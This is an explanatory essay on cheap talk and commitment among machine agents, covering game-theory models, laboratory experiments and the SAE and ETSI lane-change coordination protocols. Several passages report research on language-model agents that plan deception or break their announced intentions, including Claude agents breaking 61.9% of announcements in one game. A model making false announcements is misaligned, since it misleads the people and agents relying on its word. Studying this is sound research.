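# Declared intentions between machine agents: cheap talk or binding commitment

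## Announcements, cheap talk and commitment

Automated cars, drones and software agents often have to act before they can see what another machine will do. Increasingly, the other machine sends a message stating its next move, and the receiver plans around it. Whether the receiver should rely on that message is a question in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

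A car on a motorway slip road broadcasts by radio that it will merge ahead of a second car coming up in the nearest lane. The second car has a second or two to decide whether to brake. If it brakes and the first car waits, it has slowed down unnecessarily, but if it keeps its speed and the first car merges, they may collide.

Kita (1999), in *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section*, treated this situation as a game because each car affects what the other does. A game has players (the two cars, or strictly the software that drives them), actions open to each player, and payoffs, which are numbers that rank each player's outcomes. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving*, compute the payoffs for a nearly identical choice from travel time, how hard each car must accelerate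 or brake, and a penalty for clashing decisions. The numbers below are simpler, and only their order matters. Each cell gives the merging car's payoff first, then the motorway car's.

| | Motorway car brakes | Motorway car holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Merging car merges** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |
| **Merging car waits** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

A player's best reply is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the motorway car brakes, the merging car's best reply is to merge (3 against 0); if the motorway car holds its speed, the best reply is to wait (1 against −10). A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each player, that are best replies to one another, so no player gains by switching alone. This game has two equilibria: merge and brake, or wait and hold. Both cars do better in either equilibrium than in a crash or a mutual slowdown, but each car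 prefers a different one. The payoffs alone don't determine which equilibrium the cars will reach, but the broadcast might.

### What a costless message can do

An announcement is a message in which an agent states what it will do. It may be only cheap talk, meaning a message that binds nobody and does not itself change the payoffs. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, add that nobody can verify such messages. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) models cheap talk by adding a round of messages before the original game. Each player learns its private information, sends a message that everyone observes, and then acts.

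A cheap-talk message doesn't change the payoffs itself, but the listener's response to it can. Farrell and Rabin therefore call it a verbal confusion to conclude that cheap talk is worthless. If the motorway car brakes because of the broadcast, merging becomes the merging car's best action, so a believed announcement gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. A car that meant to wait would not gain from lying, because it does better if the motorway car keeps its speed and gets out of the way (1 against 0). With these payoffs, a costless message can settle which car goes first.

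Cheap talk can also fail to coordinate agents. Every cheap-talk game has a so-called babbling equilibrium, in which the listener ignores all messages and the speaker therefore has no reason to send informative ones. Announcements can also conflict. If the motorway car broadcasts that it will hold its speed just as the other car announces its own plan, the two messages cancel each other out, although each would be believable alone. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two pedestrians dodging the same way on a pavement.

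With other payoffs, an announcement is not credible. In Farrell and Rabin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, Susan and Roberto each choose high or low effort in a joint project. If both work hard they get 7 each, and if both slack they get 6 each. If only one slacks, the slacker gets 8 and the other gets 5. Susan can promise high effort, but slacking gives her a higher payoff whatever Roberto does, and she wants him to believe the promise whether or not she means it.

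Machines may respond to cheap talk even when they have no good reason to believe it. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small language models play four games for ten rounds, with or without one non-binding sentence from each player before each move. The sentences cut how often models changed their action from one round to the next, from 63.8% to 18.9%. They also made the cooperative action more common, by 18 to 23 percentage points across the four games, which included the prisoner's dilemma. A listener's belief is therefore poor evidence that an announcement is credible, meaning that a listener who knows the speaker's incentives has reason to believe it.

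Susan could make her announcement credible with a commitment, which is a restriction or penalty on an agent's later choice that makes keeping the announced plan its best option. She could lodge a deposit that she forfeits if she slacks. The deposit would be a commitment device, the means of creating the commitment. Any deposit larger than 1 is enough, because slacking then brings her less than 7 when Roberto works and less than 5 when he does not. But a credible announcement can be bad for the agent that makes it. Susan would be unwise to lodge a deposit alone, because Roberto would still get 8 by slacking and she would end up with 5.

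A message can use the word "commitment" without binding its sender. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that puts language models into game-like dilemmas, includes one set of scenarios in which the other party sends a message announcing what it intends to do and another in which it has signed a contract. One of the message templates refers to an official communication from the other party "confirming their commitment" to the action. The benchmark correctly classifies this template as communication, because nothing in it obliges the sender to act.

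### Plans, private facts and agreements

The car on the slip road might announce a plan by broadcasting that it will merge ahead of the motorway car. It might report private information, such as that it is carrying a patient to hospital. Or it might seek an agreement by proposing to merge ahead if the motorway car brakes, and wait for an answer. Different things make each of these messages believable.

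Vehicle engineers already draw part of this distinction. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), from the vehicle standards body SAE, separates sharing a state, sharing an intent and seeking agreement on a plan. The EU-funded project FAME bases its glossary on the same scheme. Its *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025) paraphrases a status message as "Here I am, and here is what I see", and its *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) contrasts "What I plan to do" with "What I want you to do".

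Being believed can help make a plan come true, since the speaker controls what happens, but it can't change a private fact. Farrell and Rabin illustrate the difficulty of communicating private facts with a job applicant who alone knows her ability. If only an able applicant would enjoy a demanding job, the employer can ask her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, her answer carries no information. A car's claim to be in a hurry looks like the second case, because a car with time to spare also gains when others make room for it.

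Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model covers a middle case, in which the speaker wants the listener to believe a figure somewhat above the truth (*t* + *b*, where the truth is *t*). Exact claims are not credible here, because the listener discounts them and the speaker inflates them further to compensate. Rough categories can be credible if *b* is small, since claiming the next category up may make the listener believe a higher figure than the speaker wants. This works only if overshooting hurts the speaker. An applicant who exaggerates too far lands in a job she cannot do, but it is hard to see how a car would be worse off if others overestimated its urgency.

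An agreement joins two plans and makes each depend on the other side's acceptance, but it becomes a commitment only if something enforces it. Under the definition that FAME reproduces, vehicles that have agreed on a plan may still depart from it as circumstances require, and every vehicle must drive competently whatever the others do.

### Misdeclaration and deviation

A misdeclaration is an announcement that, when made, differs from what the agent plans or from what it knows about its own needs. A deviation is an action that differs from the announced one, for whatever reason. For example, a car misdeclares if it broadcasts a merge while planning to wait. If it does plan to merge but then brakes because a lorry has closed the gap, it has deviated without misdeclaring.

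Telling these apart requires knowing the agent's plan as well as its message and action. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded all three in an experiment on language-model agents, programs that use a large language model to choose their messages and actions. Each agent wrote a private plan, then made a public announcement, then acted. Comparing the three gives four patterns: an agent may be honest throughout, be honest until it acts, be deceptive throughout, or plan to deceive but then do what it announced. However, the private plan is also text that the model generated, and it may not reflect the process that produced the action.

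A car on the motorway can observe only another car's message and movement, and honest plans often fail. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, simulated coordinated lane changes on a highway where no car lied. When cars predicted one another's paths by assuming constant speed, 57% of the coordinations succeeded in lighter traffic and 41% in denser traffic. When cars shared their intended paths, 85% and 79% succeeded. The remaining failures were mainly caused by cars more than 500 metres ahead, beyond the range of the predictions, that braked or changed lane and disturbed the traffic behind them.

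Suppose honest cars fail to do what they announced 15% of the time, and one car in twenty is a liar that always deviates. Liars would then account for about a quarter of all deviations (0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.15) ≈ 0.26), so one broken announcement is weak evidence of deceit. A long record would be much better evidence, provided the observer can recognize the same car each time.

Whether an action counts as a deviation also depends on how much the announcement ruled out. *Intent Sharing in Cooperative Maneuvering* (Wang, Avedisov and colleagues, 2024) expresses intent as a set of ranges. In one example, a car announces that for the next 8 seconds it will stay in the leftmost lane, at 29 to 32 metres per second, with its acceleration between −0.7 and 0.9 metres per second squared. Wider ranges make it less likely that unexpected events will force an honest sender to deviate, but they give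 the receiver less information about what the sender will do.

In their track tests, the main-road car sent the messages, and a computer in the merging car calculated how soon the main-road car could reach the conflict zone if it accelerated as hard as its message allowed. If the merging car would be clear of the zone by then, its driver got no warning. Without a message, the computer must assume the hardest acceleration the main-road car is physically capable of, so it warns earlier and the driver passes up safe gaps. The method rules out a missed conflict only if the main-road car stays within its announced ranges. For a machine, believing an announcement means no longer preparing for the movements it excludes, which are the dangerous ones if the announcement is false.

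### Grounds for belief

What could justify the motorway car in doing that? There are four candidates, and they often work in combination.

Shared interest is the simplest way to make an announcement credible, since it needs no equipment or enforcement. In Farrell and Rabin's example, two friends want to eat together and do not mind where, so the one who names a restaurant has no reason to lie. Drivers' interests overlap less, because both want to avoid a crash but each would prefer the other to brake.

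When interests diverge, a penalty for deviating can still make an announcement credible. The penalty may be a fine, a forfeited deposit or a damaged reputation. It has to exceed what the speaker gains by deviating, which is why Susan's deposit had to be larger than 1, and someone has to be able to impose it. That is harder when honest and dishonest failures look alike, as in the lane-change simulations.

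Verification by others means that someone besides the speaker can check the announcement. Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, argued against defining a message's meaning by the sender's beliefs and intentions, because outsiders have no uniform way to determine the inner states of agents from different builders. They can more easily compare an action with a public record of what the agent undertook to do. Checking before anyone relies on the announcement protects the listener directly, while checking afterwards deters the speaker only if some penalty follows.

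The strongest reason to believe an announcement is that the sender cannot do otherwise. Once a merging car is going too fast to stop before its lane runs out, physics almost guarantees that it will do what it announced. Game theorists capture something similar with leader-follower models, in which one player moves first and the other responds to a move already made. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes a merging model with the merging car as leader. Liu and colleagues object that on a real road it is ambiguous who leads. The objection seems right for any car that can still brake, because broadcasting "I am going first" does not remove the option of stopping. The other car also has to be able to tell when the merging car can no longer stop.

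### Why machines are not a special case

These grounds might apply to automated vehicles that broadcast their paths for the next few seconds, drone services that register flights before takeoff, programs that negotiate in board games, and language-model agents acting for people or firms. Such machines arguably deserve more trust than people do, because a designer can program a machine to do what it announces and an inspector can examine the program. Machines also carry out their plans more consistently. Wang and colleagues assume that an automated car can carry out a prescribed input with little uncertainty, while they allow for a range of possible behavior from a human driver.

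Mahajan and Zhang (2023), in *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving*, formalize an announced intent as a binding constraint. Each of their two cars maximizes its own reward, but the sender must keep its path within the intent it announced, and the receiver plans knowing that it will. In their simulated highway merge, hand-written rules make the sender comply. They leave the question of how a car should choose what to announce to future work.

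Assuming that a car must do what it announces skips the hard part, which is giving other cars reason to rely on that constraint. An owner who would arrive sooner without it has a reason to want it removed, and a manufacturer that competes on journey times has a reason to oblige. The other car receives only a radio message and never sees the code, so it can't check that the constraint is there. Even a constraint that works perfectly doesn't stop a car from misstating the facts, since it could exaggerate its urgency and then drive exactly as announced.

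An inspector can't look up whether an agent running on a language model will keep its announcements, because nobody wrote a rule for that. Testing the model may not show how it will behave under other incentives. Shi and colleagues found that groups of agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in a game where each player's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group. In a game where someone had to make a sacrifice for everybody else's benefit, agents running on the same model broke 61.9% of their announcements.

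## Aumann's stag hunt and the limits of promises

The game in which the Claude agents kept every announcement is a stag hunt, meaning that everyone does best if all cooperate, but anyone who cooperates alone does badly. In "Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing" (1990), the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that a promise to cooperate in such a game gives the listener no information, even though it looks trustworthy because a player who expects the others to cooperate wants to do the same.

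Farrell and Rabin retell his example with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, who each choose between stag and rabbits. Artemis's payoff comes first.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The game has two Nash equilibria, one where both players hunt stag and one where both hunt rabbits. Both players do better in the stag equilibrium, but hunting stag is riskier. If Artemis thinks Calliope will hunt stag with probability *p*, the expected value to Artemis is 9*p* from hunting stag and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) from hunting rabbits. Stag is better only if *p* is above 7/8, or 87.5%. At even odds, rabbits are worth 7.5 and stag only 4.5.

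Suppose Artemis promises to hunt stag. If she expects Calliope to believe her, she earns 9 by keeping the promise and 8 by breaking it, so she would want to keep it. But she would make the same promise if she meant to hunt rabbits, because she gets 8 if Calliope hunts stag and only 7 if they both hunt rabbits. The promise therefore gives Calliope no reason to change her mind. If Calliope believes a false promise, Artemis gains 1 point and Calliope, hunting stag alone, gets 0 instead of 7.

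### Two tests of a promise

Farrell and Rabin judge such messages by two tests. An announcement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signaling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it is true. Artemis's promise is self-committing but not self-signaling.

Their definition of self-signaling also includes the converse, that a speaker who means what she announces must want the listener to believe it. This affects whether anyone will send the message. Whether the listener should trust the message depends on the condition that the speaker wants it believed only when it is true, which is the test applied here.

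Farrell had already replied to Aumann in 1988. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) quotes him as calling the criticism "compelling" if a player decides on her move before her message, but saying "matters are rather unclear" if the message comes first. If Artemis has not yet decided, she can reason that Calliope will probably believe her, which makes stag her best choice. Calliope can follow that reasoning and has some reason to believe her. But the babbling equilibrium is just as consistent, because Artemis hunts rabbits if she expects Calliope to ignore her.

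Farrell and Rabin accept that Aumann's argument has force, but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to get the hunters to hunt the stag. In their business example, which has the same structure, one of two competing firms says, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine", meaning that each will keep to the cut until the other cheats. If both firms care enough about future profits, neither gains by cheating, so the proposal is self-committing. It isn't self-signaling, because a firm that plans to cheat also wants its rival to cut output for a while. By Aumann's reasoning such invitations should be harmless, yet antitrust law is against them, and Farrell and Rabin think experiments generally support the law.

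A modest penalty would answer Aumann's objection. Suppose Artemis loses 2 points if she announces stag and then hunts rabbits. The lie earns her at most 6 points, and she could have had 7 by honestly announcing rabbits, so only a hunter who means to hunt stag has reason to promise it. A penalty can therefore make the promise credible even if it is too small to force Artemis to keep it. Making stag her best choice whatever Calliope does would take a penalty above 7.

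### Two cars at a merge

Two cars that meet at a merge, each choosing whether to go or yield, could be playing any of several games.

| | Both yield | One goes, one yields | Both go |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordering problem** | 0 each | 2 for going, 1 for yielding | 0 each |
| **Chicken** | 3 each | 4 for going, 1 for yielding | 0 each |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 7 each | 8 for going, 5 for yielding | 6 each |

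In an ordering problem, which game theorists call the battle of the sexes, the cars only need to settle who goes first, and neither gains if both wait. In chicken, both slowing down is a decent result, but each car does better by going while the other yields. The prisoner's dilemma, which has the payoffs of Susan and Roberto's joint project, would suit a slow queue, where pushing in delays other people but nobody risks a serious crash.

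The next table applies the two tests to these games and, for comparison, to the stag hunt.

| Announcement | Self-committing? | Self-signaling? |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordering problem: "I will go"** | Yes. If the other car yields, going pays 2 and yielding 0. | Yes. A car planning to yield wants the other to go (1 against 0). |
| **Chicken: "I will go"** | Yes. If the other car yields, going pays 4 and yielding 3. | No. A car planning to yield also wants the other to yield (3 against 1). |
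| **Chicken: "I will yield"** | Yes. If the other car goes, yielding pays 1 and going 0. | Yes. A car planning to go doesn't want the other to go too (0 against 4). |
| **Prisoner's dilemma: "I will yield"** | No. Going pays 1 more whatever the other car does. | No. A car planning to go also wants the other to yield (8 against 6). |
| **Stag hunt: "I will hunt stag"** | Yes. If the other hunter believes it, stag pays 9 and rabbits 8. | No. A hunter planning to catch rabbits also wants the other to hunt stag (8 against 7). |

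The chicken rows are awkward for anyone designing a message system. "I will yield" is credible, but a car that means to yield has no wish to say so: it gets 1 if the other car believes it and 3 if the other car expects it to go. It would rather send "I will go", which isn't credible. (By Farrell and Rabin's full definition, "I will yield" fails too, because the honest sender doesn't want to be believed.)

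A small change in payoffs can turn one game into the other. The merge in the first section was an ordering problem with a much worse crash, and a merging car that meant to wait had no reason to lie. Suppose its payoff when both cars slow down is 2 instead of 0, perhaps because it values the extra room. A car that means to wait then gains by announcing that it will merge, because the motorway car slows down and the merging car gets 2 instead of 1. The motorway car receives the same message in both cases but not the sender's payoffs, so it can't tell from the message whether to believe it.

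### What people do in the laboratory

Economists have tested these predictions by having volunteers play a game for money. They usually pair people anonymously and change the pairs every round, so nobody can build a reputation.

In the ordering problem, players coordinate better if only one of them talks. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, compared one-way messages, two-way messages and silence. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, reports that pairs coordinated 95% of the time when one player sent a message, nearly always on the sender's preferred outcome, compared with 55% when both sent messages at once and 41% when neither did. With three rounds of two-way messages, coordination rose only to 63%. This fits the theory in Farrell (1987), *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, that talk can't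 fully coordinate players in symmetrical positions if they disagree even slightly over who gets the better role.

The same four economists found the reverse in a stag hunt. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), the safe action earned 800 points whatever the other player did, while the risky one earned 1,000 if both chose it and nothing otherwise. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, both players chose the risky action 0% of the time without messages, 53% with one-way messages and 90% with two-way messages. Crawford's explanation is that two similar players in an ordering problem need messages to settle on different roles, which is harder when both send them. In a stag hunt, each player needs reassurance about the other, so both should send messages.

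The 1992 experiment did not fully test Aumann's argument, because a player who planned to take the safe 800 would get it whatever the other player did, and so gained nothing by lying. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) compared games with and without a reason to lie, using 160 people at the University of Manchester. Each person played ten rounds, each against a different opponent. In the sessions with messages, both players completed the sentence "I intend to choose" on a computer before choosing. Some sessions used the 1992 payoffs. In others, the cautious action paid 900 if the other player took the risk and 700 if not, so a cautious player gained by persuading the other to take the risk.

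Without messages, people played the two games similarly and mostly cautiously. Messages raised the rate at which both players took the risky action from 2% to 70% in the 1992 game, but only from 5.5% to 18.5% in the game with a motive to lie, even though people announced the risky action about equally often in both games. When both players had announced it, both followed through in 137 of 148 cases in the 1992 game and in 32 of 130 in the other. Breaking the agreement made sense in that other game, because the risky action was worthwhile only if the other player was at least 87.5% likely to take it too, and after such agreements people took it only about half the time.

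Clark and colleagues also tried a game in which the promise passed both tests. The cautious action earned 900 points if the other player was cautious too and 700 if not, so a cautious player had no reason to encourage risk-taking. People still announced the risky action only 48.5% of the time, and most pairs settled for 900 each. Pairs who agreed on the risky action kept to it in 18 of 25 cases. But few people thought an extra 100 points worth the risk, so credibility alone didn't lead most pairs to the best outcome.

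In Barcelona, Charness got very different results with 252 participants. When messages were allowed, one person in each pair marked an intended action on a slip of paper, and the experimenters passed it to the other. He used three sets of stag hunt payoffs, one of which was Aumann's multiplied by ten. With those payoffs, 86% of pairs cooperated when there was a message and 17% without one.

Charness then tested Farrell's point about timing. In some sessions, senders wrote down their choice before they received the message form, and receivers knew this. In these sessions, each player earned 90 if both cooperated and 70 if both were cautious. If only one cooperated, that player earned 10 and the cautious player earned 80. The table compares these sessions with the others that used the same payoffs, and with a prisoner's dilemma.

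| | Senders who announced cooperation | Of these, senders who cooperated | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag hunt, message before choice** | 95% | 96% | 88% |
| **Stag hunt, choice before message** | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| **Stag hunt, no message** | | | 13% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, message before choice** | 79% | 10% | 2% |

A receiver in this stag hunt should cooperate only if the sender is more than about 86% likely to do so. Announcements of cooperation were accurate well above that rate when senders sent the message before choosing, but far below it when they chose first. A feeling of being bound by whatever one has put in writing can't explain this difference, because most senders in the prisoner's dilemma sessions promised to cooperate and then didn't.

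Charness sees no obvious theoretical reason for the order to matter, since the receiver cannot see the sender's choice in either case. But a sender who writes "cooperate" before choosing can expect the receiver to believe it, and then cooperating pays 90 while caution pays 80. A sender who has already chosen caution can only gain from falsely writing "cooperate", earning 80 if the receiver believes it and 70 if not. Charness suggests that choosing first draws people's attention to this self-interest, which makes the message less credible.

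Cooperation varied widely between the groups of six in which people played, which the averages don't show. When the choice came first, one group cooperated after every cooperative message, while in another only 3 of the 46 choices that followed such messages were cooperative. With only six such groups, the most cautious statistical test found no significant difference between these sessions and those without messages, but it did find one between these sessions and those in which the message came first.

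Software that computes a path and then broadcasts it follows the order that worked badly in Barcelona. Unlike the senders there, it can still revise its path after sending the message, so the comparison is loose. Even so, the 88% figure is a poor guide to how much cars should rely on one another's broadcasts.

The gap between Manchester and Barcelona is harder to explain. Charness ran two extra sessions with the Manchester payoffs, which gave cautious players a motive to lie, and 84% of pairs cooperated, against 18.5% in Manchester. He mentions several possible reasons, including one-way rather than two-way messages, paper rather than computers, and different expectations among the students, but cannot say which mattered. His results refute the claim that a self-serving promise can never inform anyone, but a designer can't use them to predict how far to trust a new population of senders.

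A listener might do better to look at what the other player did last time. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared cheap talk with seeing an opponent's action from the previous round, in three simple games. Both led to more cooperation and higher payoffs than no information. Which worked better depended on the game.

### When lying pays

Unlike stag hunters, enemies want different outcomes. Cheap talk between fully rational enemies conveys nothing, because any response that helped the listener would hurt the speaker. Yet enemies do try to mislead each other about their plans, as the Allies did in 1944 when they feinted at Calais before landing in Normandy. Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, explains such lies by dropping the assumption that everyone is fully rational. Some players in his model tell the truth or believe what they hear out of habit, and the rational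 players take this into account.

The lecture slides *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* give a payoff table for the D-Day case, with the Allies' payoff first. Calais is closer to England, so an undefended Calais is the better target.

| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| **Allies attack Calais** | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| **Allies attack Normandy** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

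If everyone is rational, both sides have to be unpredictable. The Allies attack Calais 40% of the time, the Germans defend it 60% of the time, and the Allies average 0.2.

A simplified version of Crawford's idea shows how habitual truth-tellers change the outcome. Suppose half of all Allied commanders always attack Calais and always say so. The rational half also announce Calais, but attack Normandy. The Germans know that half the announcements are false, but they still do best to defend Calais. That earns them 0 on average, while defending Normandy would earn them −0.5, because losing an undefended Calais would do them so much damage. The lying commanders therefore find Normandy undefended and get 1 instead of 0.2, while the truthful ones attack a defended Calais and get −1.

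With these payoffs, lying brings an advantage only if truth-tellers make up more than 40% of Allied commanders. If there are fewer, the Germans would defend Normandy if the rational commanders always attacked it, so those commanders have to attack Calais some of the time, and their payoff returns to 0.2. The Allies can also gain by announcing Normandy and attacking Calais if more than 40% of German commanders believe whatever they hear. Crawford finds some cases in which rational players exploit naive ones without being fooled themselves, and others in which the rational players' strategies protect everyone from exploitation.

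Cars that always announce their plans honestly would be habitual truth-tellers of this kind. The more of them there are, the more sensible it is for other cars to act on announcements, and the more a dishonest car can gain from a false one. Both drivers lose in a crash, so the comparison applies only to which of them has to give way, where their interests conflict.

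## Lane-change negotiation under SAE J3186 and the ETSI design

Engineers in the United States and Europe have designed message systems that let one car ask another for room to change lanes. Both designs account for the possibility that a car will agree to a maneuver and then not carry it out, so the car that asked can't rely on the answer for its safety.

The American design is SAE International's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023), known as J3186. BSI, the British standards body, lists the March 2023 edition as current. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has been working on its own standard and set out the main ideas in a preparatory study, *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024).

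### Four classes of cooperation

J3216, the SAE taxonomy from the first section, sorts cooperation between vehicles into four classes.

| Class | What the sender transmits | Example | What the receiver has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status sharing** | Facts about the present | A car broadcasts its position and speed | Nothing |
| **Intent sharing** | Its own plan | A car broadcasts its path for the next few seconds | Nothing |
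| **Agreement seeking** | A plan that involves others | A car asks another to slow down and let it in | Accept or refuse |
| **Prescriptive** | An instruction | A police motorcyclist directs a car to stop | Comply, with a few exceptions |

Prescriptive messages, which ETSI compares to a red traffic light, come closest to a binding rule, but they bind the receiver, not the sender. The sender needs permission from a public authority. A car that disobeys a roadside instruction might have to record its reason for a later inspection. A car that announces its own plan or accepts another car's request has no such obligation.

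Under the SAE definition, as reproduced by FAME, vehicles "may not follow a planned future action" (that is, they might not) and must drive competently "regardless of others' actions". SAE also says it is not suggesting that automated driving needs this kind of cooperation to be safe. Cooperation is supposed to improve traffic flow and add to safety, but each car has to be safe without it.

### A negotiation under J3186

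A J3186 negotiation begins when one vehicle sends a request. According to ETSI's summary of the standard, the requested maneuver can have several parts. For each part, the request identifies the vehicle that will perform it, the vehicles it affects, the timing, and the piece of road it needs. The sender can describe that piece of road as a box at a fixed position, a box next to one or two particular vehicles, or a path.

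Each affected vehicle then accepts or refuses, and a single refusal ends the negotiation. Once all of them have accepted, the requesting vehicle sends a reservation message to confirm that it is going ahead. The vehicles can cancel the maneuver if traffic changes. Otherwise it ends when the requesting vehicle reports that it has finished. Ambulances, police cars and other special vehicles use a separate protocol that doesn't wait for everyone's consent.

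Unanimous consent matters most when a maneuver needs help from several cars. If two cars have to make room and only one does, that car slows down for nothing, like a player who hunts the stag alone in a stag hunt. Because no car starts the maneuver until all have accepted, a refusal only delays the group briefly. But the rule can't help when a car accepts and then fails to make room.

### The ETSI design

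In ETSI's basic concept, every car regularly broadcasts its planned trajectory, the path and timing it plans to follow. A car that would prefer a path blocked by a car with the right of way also broadcasts a requested trajectory. The other car sends no explicit yes or no, but consents by changing its own planned trajectory to leave room. If its planned trajectory stays the same, the request has failed.

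*A Survey on Decentralized Cooperative Maneuver Coordination for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Maksimovski, Festag and Facchi, 2021) traces this idea to a 2018 proposal by Lehmann and colleagues. It also points out that the changed trajectory doesn't refer to any particular request, so the requesting car has to infer that its request caused the change, although the other car might have slowed down for something else. ETSI's extensions therefore include explicit acceptances and refusals, along with a number that shows how much a car would gain or lose from a maneuver.

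When planned trajectories conflict, the car without the right of way under traffic law must change its plan, for example by slowing down. The other car may also adapt if it finds that acceptable. A conflict that persists implies that the cars have assessed the situation differently, and all of them must then use a fallback, which is normally to slow down. ETSI gives the example of a car joining a motorway that accepts coming within one second of a collision, while the car already there requires a larger margin. The joining car detects no conflict, so it has no reason to give way.

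These rules remove much of the uncertainty from the merge in the first section, because right of way selects one of its two equilibria before either car sends a message. A request is a proposal to switch to the other equilibrium, and if it fails, the car with right of way still goes first.

Right of way doesn't always determine which car goes first. In ETSI's lane-change example, two cars on either side of a middle lane have an equal right to move into it, so the first to send its intent and trajectory gets the gap. This rule gives a car a reason to announce a lane change before it has decided to make one.

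Other researchers have proposed more formal exchanges. In a 2019 protocol that Maksimovski and colleagues describe, the requesting car sends a REQUEST, the others reply with a PROMISE listing paths they could take, and the requesting car picks a combination and sends a CONFIRM. It then waits for one more round of broadcasts to see whether the others have adopted the promised paths, and it can abandon the maneuver if they haven't. If the CONFIRM reaches only one of two helping cars, that car changes its path unnecessarily. This shouldn't endanger it, because the protocol allows only collision-free paths. Another protocol calls its acceptance message COMMIT, but that message doesn't bind the sender either.

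ETSI's own standard, TS 103 561, was at draft 0.0.8 in June 2024 and draft 0.0.9 in January 2025. *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026) still described it in June 2026 as being standardized. Meanwhile, ETSI has added an optional field for the sender's planned trajectory to the cooperative awareness message, which European cars with V2V radio broadcast to give their position and speed. The field is in Release 2 of the message, in a January 2025 specification, and cars would transmit it about once a second. Intent sharing is optional in J3186 too, so a car can use these systems without routinely broadcasting its plans.

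### One lane change, step by step

Standards leave many details open, including how long a car should wait for an answer. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, in *Towards effective V2X maneuver coordinations* (2024), filled in these details with a state machine, which is a list of the states a program can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Their design follows J3186's general framework but borrows the planned and desired trajectories from the 2018 proposal.

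Suppose a car is stuck behind a lorry and plans to move into the next lane, where another car is coming up from behind. It calculates that it could complete the lane change in 4 seconds if the other car slowed down a little. The table shows what happens if all goes well. The times between 0 and 0.3 seconds are illustrative, since they depend on how fast the cars respond.

| Time | Requesting car | Assisting car |
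|---|---|---|
| **0 s** | Sends a request and repeats it every 100 ms | Receives the request and decides |
| **0.1 s** | Waits for an answer | Accepts, repeating its response every 100 ms |
| **0.2 s** | Receives the response and sends a confirmation every 100 ms | Waits for the confirmation |
| **0.3 s** | Watches for a large enough gap | Receives the confirmation and starts to brake |
| **About 4 s** | Changes lanes and goes back to ordinary broadcasts | Sees the ordinary broadcast and stops assisting |

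Each request contains both cars' identities, a maneuver number, and the start and expected finish times, so both cars can run the same timers. If the requesting car receives no acceptance within 1 second, it gives up. Once the maneuver starts, the cars allow 3 seconds beyond the expected finish, so this maneuver, expected to finish at 4 seconds, would time out at 7 seconds. The cars plan only 5 seconds ahead, so the longest time from first request to final timeout is 8 seconds.

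There is no message for refusing a request. A car that declines sends its next ordinary broadcast within 100 milliseconds, and the requesting car infers from that broadcast that the request hasn't been accepted.

In the group's later simulations, the assisting car brakes at 2 metres per second squared for 1 second and then holds its new speed, which is 2 metres per second (about 7 km/h) slower. In the example, this would widen the gap by about 6 metres by the 4-second mark and 12 metres by 7 seconds. If the lane change never happens, the assisting car has lost those 12 metres, less than half a second of travel at 120 km/h, and has to speed up again. Cars behind it may have had to brake as well.

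The assisting car brakes only after it receives a confirmation, so it doesn't slow down for a car that has already given up. But if every confirmation gets lost, the assisting car drops out after 1 second while the requesting car still treats the agreement as active. The requesting car keeps waiting for a gap until an ordinary broadcast from the assisting car shows that it has dropped out, or until time runs out. This wastes time but shouldn't cause a crash, because the requesting car changes lanes only when it has enough room.

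The group's 2026 version has the assisting car send a status message every 100 milliseconds while it helps, which makes it easier to notice when the help stops. *When Cooperation Should End* (2026) adds a cancellation message and a matching state to the state machine. The 2024 study had recommended this so that a requesting car that can no longer change lanes could release its helper, which would otherwise hold the gap until the timeout.

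### How often an agreed lane change happens

Molina-Masegosa and colleagues tested the 2024 design in simulated traffic on a 5-kilometre highway with three lanes in each direction. Four-fifths of the vehicles were cars with a preferred speed of around 120 km/h, and the rest were trucks with a preferred speed of about 80 km/h. All the vehicles followed the protocol honestly.

| Vehicles per km per lane | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
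|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lane change completed as planned** | 62.3% | 54.8% | 43.1% | 27.0% |
| **Negotiation failed** | 9.3% | 8.4% | 14.2% | 24.9% |
| **Agreed, but lane change not completed as planned** | 28.4% | 36.8% | 42.7% | 48.0% |

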